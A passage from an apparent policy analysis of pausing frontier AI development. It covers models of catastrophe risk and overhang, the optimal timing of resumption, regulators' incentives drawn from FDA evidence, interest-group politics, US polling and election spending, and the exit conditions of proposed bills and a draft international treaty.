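So in this model the overhang, which is Barnett's reason to fear lifting a pause, makes the pause worthwhile. But a pause that starts later holds the laboratory at a more dangerous model. For a 12-month pause, this added danger cancels the benefit of the overhang if the pause starts at month 12.8, when by Gan's equations the laboratory has covered only about a third of the range of capability. Starting any later raises the risk. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the break-even point is month 30, and a pause at the start of the period lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

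The result depends on Gan's stated assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A laboratory that advances twice as fast runs twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total stays the same. But doubling the speed might more than double the monthly hazard, because developers would have less time to examine each model before building the next and, as Bostrom notes, the world would have less chance to adapt to weaker systems first. If step hazard per month rose with the square of speed, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. Nobody knows how danger depends on speed, so the model shows only that an overhang could reduce risk.

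A slowdown does worse than an early pause when safety research is useless. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of the laboratory's compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The laboratory then spends longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. This is a problem if, as Barnett expects, officials would respond to the overhang by lifting a pause very slowly. Delay at the end of development protects people only if researchers learn something during it.

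### When safety research works

If safety research does reduce danger, a longer pause can help much more. Gan values a month of pause by what researchers learn in it and how much danger remains for that knowledge to reduce:

value of a month = (knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of the model already in use

To set the productivity of research, Gan assumes, again from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a one-year pause at the start with no growth in compute would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a month's pause at the start of development reduces the total hazard by 0.117. A month's pause helps less the later it begins. After month 15.9 of the 18, starting a pause does more harm than good, because the laboratory's current model is already dangerous in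 itself and little of the danger is still to come.

The same method gives a probability of catastrophe of about 18% for a two-year pause at the start and 8% for a three-year one. Each added year reduces the risk by less than the one before, but no extension increases it, because the calculation includes no growing jump and assumes that researchers never run out of useful work. This corresponds to *k* = 0 in the formula with *k* and *s*.

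Gan also finds that the safest choice is always either no pause or the longest pause the deadline allows, when compute grows but the laboratory returns to its old pace of development after the pause. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, when a rival would catch up with the halted leader. The calculation leaves out what customers lose while they wait.

How the laboratory uses the pause matters as much as how long it lasts. In the main scenario, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the laboratory moves its research compute into safety work, but by 12 points if it uses all its compute to serve customers. A regulator deciding whether to extend a pause should therefore find out what companies have done with the time so far.

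An early pause may also teach researchers less, because stronger models may be more informative and lessons from weak models may not carry over to them. If the productivity of safety work triples over the period and half of any early knowledge becomes useless, Gan's best starting date moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 points, only slightly more than the 45 points from pausing at the beginning.

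The larger problem is that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. By Gan's calculation, safety researchers must then cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17 months even if they have all the laboratory's compute. If they are half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes at least 34 months, and the deadline allows only 30. Unless the regulator can rule that out, it cannot promise both a limit on the hazard and a date for resumption.

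Most of these numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan notes that others put the danger much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The model also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, which might not hold during a long pause.

### The danger of standing still

A regulator who assumes the world is safe without further progress will overestimate the safety of a pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping development leaves people exposed to any dangerous technology that already exists. Further progress can lower the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner. It also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

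This is an argument for ending a pause that leaves dangerous systems in use, but it applies only partly to AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered speeding up all technology together. A pause on large training runs stops one technology and can let defensive research continue. The argument is stronger against a pause that also halts the use of AI in medicine or computer security.

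Bostrom makes the cost of waiting more concrete. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to prevent most such deaths. In his basic model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. The yearly death rates are therefore *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the wait that gives people the most years of life on average is

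*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

By this calculation, if the starting risk is 20%, the best wait is about eight months when the risk falls by 10% a year, 2.6 years when it falls by 50% a year, and 1.3 years when it falls by 90% a year. The wait is shorter at 90% than at 50% because researchers finish most of the work sooner. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate.

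Bostrom's formula has no jump, but replacing *r* with *s* − *k* adds one. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 10% and *s* = 0.3, the best wait without a jump is about a year. With *k* = 0.1, the best wait is zero, even though waiting three years would almost halve the risk. This is because the first year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of the population die of other causes in that year. A modest jump can therefore remove the case for waiting even when it is much too small to make later lifting more dangerous.

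Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the background dangers that accumulate in the meantime, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. That is well below the 12% in the example of the trap, and far below what would be acceptable on Bostrom's assumptions. On Bostrom's figures, launching at once gives people more years of life on average than never launching, as long as the risk of extinction is under 97%. A regulator who shared his values would never be trapped in the way described above, because launching would almost always be better than a ban, even if the risk rose at every review.

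Those values are controversial. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, not those of the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best when future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

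Even under Bostrom's approach, a ban is sometimes the best outcome. If safety progress only just offsets the added risk from a growing jump in capabilities when the pause is lifted, the risk of lifting it never falls. With future years of life discounted at 3% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that the best policy is to launch immediately if the risk stays at 20%, but never to launch if it stays at 50%.

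### How much risk to accept

The acceptable risk depends on what more growth is worth to people who are already fairly well off. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and must choose when to switch it off. As Bostrom summarises the paper, the best time to do so depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

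*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the extinction risk a planner will tolerate depends sharply on relative risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is above 1, the benefit of more consumption approaches a ceiling, and the planner tolerates very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. If it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and more still when growth is faster. Two regulators who agree on all the facts about a pause could therefore still disagree about whether to end it, because they value extra consumption differently.

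Both models imply that a fixed limit such as 12% is a simplification, though neither describes a pause directly. In an economy that kept growing, people would have more to lose each year and less to gain from further growth, so a public-spirited regulator might demand a lower risk at each review. This effect would be small over three years, but over several decades it could make a pause considerably harder to end, even if the danger stayed the same.

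Medical progress could have a similar effect. If people stopped dying of old age, they would lose much less by waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, a drop in mortality to the level he expects after a successful launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. Conversely, if AI systems already in use made the world more dangerous, each month of delay would be more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter.

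*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that adopts a new technology gradually while learning about its harms. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This suggests that the larger the jump in capability when an AI pause ends, the more slowly businesses should adopt the new systems, and a government could control adoption separately from training. But if officials can learn about the harms only by watching people use the technology, they will learn little from a complete halt, however long it lasts.

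A regulator might also postpone the decision for no good reason. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge. People often give far more weight to an immediate danger than to a distant one, so waiting can seem right on every date the regulator sets. Repeated delay can also result from decisions that are each reasonable. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they can expect to live through another postponement, and by the time they are old, younger people will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries that a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over when to proceed, could keep postponing.

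## Why officials and interest groups may prefer to extend a pause

The regulators in the examples so far wanted whatever was best for the public. Real officials also have careers and an agency's reputation to protect, and they hear more from some groups than from others. These pressures could lead them to extend a pause when the public would be better off without it, or to end it too soon.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

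An official who reviews a pause can err by lifting it while the next systems are still too dangerous, or by keeping it when they are safe enough. Lifting it too early is what the political scientist Heimann calls an error of commission, in which an agency carries out the wrong policy. Keeping it too long is an error of omission, in which the agency fails to act when it should. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* notes that earlier research had mostly ignored errors of omission.

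The public can easily overlook the harm done by extending a pause. If an AI system caused a disaster three months after a pause ended, reporters would soon find out who signed the order ending it. If that official had extended the pause instead, some people might have died of diseases that a better system would have helped to cure, but nobody could identify them or prove that the cure would have come.

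A disaster doesn't prove that lifting the pause was a mistake, since a good decision can turn out badly. Carpenter and Ting similarly argue that if the FDA, the American drug regulator, withdraws a drug because of side effects that no test could have revealed beforehand, the approval was not necessarily an error. An official might not count on voters to make that distinction after a catastrophe.

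Fear of blame changes how much risk an official will accept. In the earlier example, the regulator lifted the pause only if the risk of catastrophe was below 12%. One way to arrive at such a limit is to compare *G*, what society gains from lifting, with *H*, what it loses in a catastrophe. Lifting is worthwhile as long as *p* × *H* is less than *G*, so the limit is

*p* = *G* ÷ *H* = 12%

An official who weighs harm twice as heavily replaces *H* with 2*H*, and accepts only 6%. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out the gains, the figure is nearer 6.4%.)

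In the earlier example where the risk starts at 10% and the growing jump outpaces safety work, the public-spirited regulator had about 1.8 years to lift the pause. The official with the 6% limit has no acceptable date, because the risk starts above that limit and keeps rising.

In the version where safety work outpaces the jump, the public-spirited regulator can lift the pause immediately, while the other official waits about two and a half years. An official who also notices only half the benefits has a limit of 3% and waits six years.

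### Evidence from drug approval

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on whether officials behave like this. The standard rules for clinical trials allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work, but a 10% or 20% chance of missing one that does, according to *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* and *Is the Fda Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*.

One study calculates which limit on the chance of approving a useless drug would do patients the least harm overall. The FDA's standard limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best limit is 27.9%, about eleven times the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit is below 2.5%. The FDA's standard is therefore too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, which looks more like the result of applying one rule to every disease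 than of a general fear of blame.

Delay can also do measurable damage. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against slow ethical review, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a 1962 law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Peltzman found that the law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and that consumers had lost on balance. Congress wrote the law, and the study is evidence about its effects rather than the motives of the officials who applied it.

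*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 empirical studies, five of them by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors. Carpenter argues that the FDA protects its reputation and is therefore most cautious about drugs whose failure would damage that reputation most.

The FDA's responses to its outside advisers' votes partly support him. McCormack found that when the agency disagreed with advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2015, 81% of the disagreements were refusals of a product the advisers supported. But Daval and colleagues, who followed such votes until 2021, found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after they had voted against approval.

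Patients can also put pressure on officials who delay. Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the groups campaigning for them were richer and the disease received more media attention, with AIDS drugs as the clearest example. In 2016, after a strong campaign by patients, the agency approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, despite a negative committee vote. A senior official overruled her own scientists, partly because she worried that a refusal might ruin the manufacturer. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation, and a congressional inquiry later criticised the shortened review.

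Congress has also pushed the Food and Drug Administration to move faster. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency has worked to deadlines. The economist Mary Olson estimated that the fees cut average review times by 34%, beyond the effect of extra resources. Carpenter and colleagues attributed the faster reviews to additional staff instead. They also found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need safety warnings or be withdrawn later. A firm date for deciding whether to lift a pause might likewise lead officials who would otherwise be too cautious to decide too hastily.

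As Forrest and colleagues point out, two research programmes produced more than half of the 15 studies, and most of the studies measured how fast the FDA decided, not how well. The evidence suggests that officials fear blame for harm, but this fear weakens when the people who suffer from delay can make themselves heard. People harmed by an AI pause might find that difficult. The families who campaigned for eteplirsen knew which drug they wanted, but patients can't campaign for a medicine that an AI system would have discovered if a company had been allowed to train it.

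### How an expected jump adds to the fear of blame

The first AI systems after a pause might be far more capable than the last ones before it, whereas a drug doesn't become stronger while the FDA reviews it. Any harm from those systems would probably come soon after the decision to lift the pause.

Suppose any harm from lifting the pause would be spread evenly over ten years, and the official expects to stay in the job for two. A fifth of the expected harm would then occur during the official's time in office. If a jump brought half of the harm into those two years, the official would face two and a half times as much, even though the total expected harm had not changed.

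Some benefits would come sooner as well, such as higher profits and better software. But new medicines would still have to go through clinical trials, so a successor might get the credit for them.

The jump also gives an official a selfish reason to extend. In the example where the risk rises, another year's delay increases it from 10% to 11.1%, but a successor may have to make the next decision. An official who expects to still be in office at the next review has the opposite incentive, because lifting now is safer than lifting later. Frequent changes of leadership would therefore make it more tempting to leave the decision to a successor.

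### Who gains from an extension

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake are easier to organise than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, each member is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. A policy that gives a great deal to a few companies and costs everyone else a little can therefore last for decades.

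The table lists what different groups could gain from extending a pause. Most entries are inferred from the groups' situations, because there is no general pause for them to lobby over.

| Group | Reasons to want an extension | Reasons to want the pause lifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies with leading models on sale** | No competitor can launch a much stronger product, and they save the cost of training one | Growth slows, and others may catch up below the limit |
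| **New entrants** | They have time to match existing models | They can't overtake the leaders |
| **Owners of chips and data centres** | Few, though customers for existing models may keep the equipment busy | Idle equipment earns nothing and becomes outdated |
| **Workers who fear replacement** | Stronger systems stay out of their jobs for longer | Some would get better tools or better-paid work |
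| **Security agencies** | Criminals and hostile states get fewer new tools, at least at home | Foreign agencies may get ahead |
| **People awaiting medical advances** | They share in any protection from catastrophe | Treatments may arrive in time |
| **The regulator's own staff** | They keep their budget and authority | They escape blame for the costs of delay |

Whether an extension helps the leading companies depends on what the pause forbids. If it forbids only larger training runs, smaller developers can use better methods to match the leaders' models, so the leaders lose some of their advantage every month. The Sanders–Casar bill also bars new releases, so a smaller developer couldn't sell a new rival product above the threshold, and the established companies would have more reason to want an extension.

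Workers are a large group, and 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll from March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. But existing models would remain in use during most kinds of pause, so an extension would protect workers only from the additional abilities of new models.

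Olson's argument doesn't clearly imply that a pause would last. Owners of chips and data centres are few, rich and well organised, and most of them would want the pause lifted. They would face a strong lobby for extension only if leading AI companies found the pause profitable, or if trade unions could organise the workers who fear replacement.

### When people don't know whether they would gain

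Voters may oppose lifting a pause even if most of them would benefit. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains how this can happen when voters know how many people will gain from a change but not which ones.

Suppose 40 of 100 voters work in an industry that will certainly benefit from a reform. The other 60 work in an industry that will shrink, but 20 of them will move to better jobs and gain too. Everyone who benefits gains $2,000, and the remaining 40 voters lose $2,000 each. The reform therefore benefits 60 voters and makes the group $40,000 richer overall.

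If everyone knew their own future, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 workers in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2,000, which is an expected loss of about $667. So all 60 vote against the reform, even though they are rational and not averse to risk, and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

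Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them later regret, but they then find out how it affected them and can repeal it. If they reject a good reform, they do not learn how it would have affected them, so they have no new reason to change their minds. Over time, this favors the existing rule.

Fernandez and Rodrik describe how authoritarian governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies to trade despite opposition from business. Once the new policies were in place, business became their firmest defender.

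Before a pause, the same uncertainty helps protect AI development, because people don't know who would gain from stopping it. Once a pause is in force, lifting it becomes the reform with uncertain winners. An accountant may believe that better AI would make the country richer and still vote to extend the pause, because she can't tell whether it would enrich her or replace her.

The argument is weaker for AI than for trade, for two reasons. People would keep learning about AI during a pause, from models already in use and from countries that had not stopped. They also consider more than their own interests when they judge AI. In an October 2026 survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society. A third saw a high risk of it leading to human extinction.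 Some of these people might support extending a pause even if they were certain to gain from lifting it.

Companies can also try to show voters who would benefit. Build American AI, a group that supports data centres, spent over $5 million on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas before the November elections, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). In one advertisement, the group mentioned the electricians, engineers and manufacturers the industry employs, and claimed that data centres had created over 95,000 jobs in Ohio.

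### Do limits protect established companies?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of asking for rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, complaining in 2023 that OpenAI wanted regulation only for artificial general intelligence or for models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". A pause on large training runs would also spare existing products.

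In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller competitor could take that as a promise to protect the leading companies' position.

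The usual answer is that thresholds exempt existing models because the main worry is about more capable ones, and that the costs fall on the few companies rich enough to train them. Anthropic's other requests also fit poorly with a plan to shelter itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, notes on his blog thezvi that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Amodei also opposes a pause and wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every regulation.

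A rule can protect established companies even when nobody intended it to. The evidence from drug regulation is mixed. Mary Olson found that in the early 1990s the FDA was quicker to review drugs from large companies and from frequent applicants, though this advantage shrank after fees were introduced. Carpenter and colleagues found little or no such effect, but did find that the first drug of its kind received the fastest review, which they attributed to pressure from patients rather than the company's power. If an AI regulator behaved similarly, the first companies to apply after a pause would have an advantage even if they had not captured the regulator.

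### What voters want

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share who thought it was developing too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center had found similar shares, with 63% saying too fast and 2% too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

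Pollsters have asked about a pause less often. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.

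Poll answers depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred compulsory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban when the only alternative was no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

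None of these surveys asked whether the government should extend a pause that was already in force. Many people who would support a pause until safety rules exist might want to end it once the rules are in place. An official could claim public support for the first extension if the rules were not ready, but would have a weaker claim after that.

It is also unclear how many people would base their vote on the issue. Shortly before the November elections, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. In exit polls, however, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor", according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation). The question combined the two, and many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, so the result can't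 show how many voters care about the dangers of training new models.

### The money on each side

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised about $126 million by the end of October. Truthdig reports that $100 million of this came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

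NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported after the vote that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. HR NEWS cites an estimate from the Intercept that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

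The networks opposed each other most clearly in a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future a further $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled after OpenAI's employees protested.

These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Many of the advertisements didn't mention it and instead praised candidates in general terms, for example for fighting for local jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The money may have mattered more as a warning to politicians. But NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's spending.

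Neither network was campaigning for a pause, and both promote AI. Their spending shows that the industry can pay for a long political fight, but not whether each company would support lifting a pause. NDTV Profit also notes that a determined lobby can block a federal law much more easily than pass one. This now helps opponents of regulation, but if only a new law could end a pause, as in the data-centre bill, it would help whoever wanted to keep the pause.

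### Pressure to lift a pause too early

Officials can also be blamed for waiting. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has also said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", as TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reported.

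Some of the harms of a pause would be easy to see. People could point to an empty data centre and name its owner, and a fall in technology shares would affect millions of people's savings. If a Chinese company released a model better than any American one, reporters could connect the release with the most recent vote to extend the pause.

So far, most voters favor caution when asked to choose. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries such as China. But the CBS News survey found that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. People can hold both views while the United States leads, but a pause might force them to choose.

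Suppose an official gives the losses from delay twice as much weight as the public should. That official would accept a risk of 24% instead of 12%. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and safety work outpaces the jump, the official would lift the pause on the first day, although the public would do better to wait about two and a half years. Lifting a pause too early might be a worse mistake than extending it unnecessarily, because a later official can still end a pause but can't undo a catastrophe.

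Whether a pause is more likely to be extended needlessly or lifted too early probably depends on who decides. People would hold the head of a safety agency responsible mainly for accidents, so needless extension is the greater risk with that official. A president is also held responsible for the economy and the country's position against its rivals. With Trump in office, lifting the pause too early seems the greater risk, even though 67% of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI.

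## Who decides that a pause may end, and on what proof

The law that creates a pause also sets its exit condition, which determines who can end the pause and what happens if nobody acts. The table compares four common kinds of exit condition, though a real law may combine them.

| Exit condition | Who must act to end the pause | If nobody acts | How the pause can last too long | How it can end too soon |
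|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed date** | Nobody | The pause ends | Lawmakers keep renewing it | The date arrives before the danger has passed |
| **A technical finding** | Researchers, and whoever certifies their results | The pause continues | No evidence meets the standard | Developers pass the test without removing the danger |
| **A vote by a designated body** | Enough of its members | The pause usually continues | A member with a veto holds out | Members give in to pressure |
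| **A new law** | The legislature and usually the head of state | The pause continues | A minority blocks the bill | A new majority repeals the pause despite the danger |

Whether a pause continues or expires by default can matter more than how many people support it. Suppose a pause passes the US Senate with exactly 60 votes, the number needed to overcome a filibuster. If it continues until Congress repeals it, 20 of those 60 senators must change sides before the Senate can vote to end it. If it expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, it lapses if just one of them changes sides. A pause with 41 to 59 supporters in the Senate therefore survives under the first rule but lapses under the second.

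A fixed end date is the best protection against a ban that nobody chose, but it means the pause ends regardless of the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that developers who expect a pause to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing for a burst of work, which would make the jump larger when development resumes. Everyone with a stake in the outcome also knows when to lobby.

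Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause can end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued its rules, without any finding that AI has become safer. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules. Companies would still need the department's permission to develop or distribute covered models afterward, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could therefore keep a particular model off the market long after the pause had ended.

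### Scientific consensus and public consent

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026, it had 71,390 signatures.

The statement is a public appeal, not a draft law, and it leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met. A legislature that adopted it would have to choose which scientists count and how many must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead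 to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If the law defined consensus as nine in ten researchers putting that chance below 10%, the 38% would have to fall to 10%. If it required only a majority, the survey would already have met the condition, before anyone had solved the problem that led people to sign the statement.

Public consent is just as hard to define. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. A government could measure a change in public opinion by poll, referendum or election, and each might give a different result.

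Requiring both conditions makes an early end less likely and a very long prohibition more likely. Scientists might agree that a method works while the public remains afraid, or the public might lose interest in the danger while scientists remain divided. Public opinion would probably follow scientific opinion to some extent, since a real scientific consensus would reassure many people.

Interested parties could also distort the judgement. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a government sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. Others might try to keep a restriction in place after safe development becomes possible. Many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want to resume, but excluding them would remove much of the expertise.

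### Ending a pause by passing a law

The data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would leave the decision to end it to Congress. It would stop the building and upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and of any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very high power per rack, whatever its use.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* sets two requirements for ending it. Congress must pass one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results, and one of those laws must expressly terminate the moratorium. The list includes:

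- federal approval of AI products before their release;
- policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and that share the industry's wealth with the public;
- no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and no harm to the environment or the climate, from new data centres;
- a right for affected communities to approve or reject each data centre;
- no government subsidies, and union jobs with strong labour standards.

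The House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to pass a law repealing the moratorium. Forty-one senators could block repeal with a filibuster, a majority of the House could vote it down, and a president could sustain a veto with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives. Party leaders and committee chairs also have an informal veto, because they largely control which bills reach a vote.

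One Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the moratorium, though the same three institutions would still have to agree. The list's effect would be mainly political, because each item would give some lawmakers a reason to withhold their votes. For example, a senator who was satisfied with the safety rules might hold out for stronger unions.

Congress has already struggled with one item on the list, the effect of data centres on electricity bills. In September 2026, a single Democratic senator blocked a House-passed bill on the subject because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader energy bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need, though this was only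 a procedural vote (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Compromise on a single item is evidently possible, but most of the opponents were Democrats, whose party is more sympathetic to limits on data centres. Lawmakers who want strict rules can therefore delay the laws that would end a moratorium.

Many data centres might remain impossible to build even after Congress ended the pause, because local communities would have a veto over each site and have shown that they would use it. More than 100 had passed their own moratoria by March 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that voters passed about 33 local restrictions on data centres in the November elections, mostly because of electricity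 bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

The bill also bans exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export ban has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium unless Congress changed it too.

All this depends on the bill passing, which needs the same broad agreement. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported somewhat more support in June. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors, and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had also called for a national moratorium.

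### A treaty with no end date

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a full draft of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for smaller runs above 10²². It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and hold a review conference every three years. All member countries could attend, but only the council could amend the agreement, and only by consensus. If its members disagreed, the existing rules would stay in force, so the halt would continue without a vote to extend it.

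Each new member of the council would add another veto. Suppose that at each review every member has a 70% chance of favouring an end to the halt, independently of the others. Two members would both favour it in 49% of reviews, but five would all favour it in only 17%. In practice, members would see much of the same evidence, so they would agree more often than this.

The arrangement could also end the halt too soon. If the United States and China both decided they would benefit from resuming development, they could weaken the limits over the objections of every other country. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them.

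A technical body under a Director-General could make some changes more quickly. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The body could also let particular activities, such as medical AI, exceed the main limit unless a council member vetoed the exemption. Some useful work could then resume without ending the agreement.

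The agreement itself has unlimited duration, and none of its articles sets out a finding that would end it. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions:

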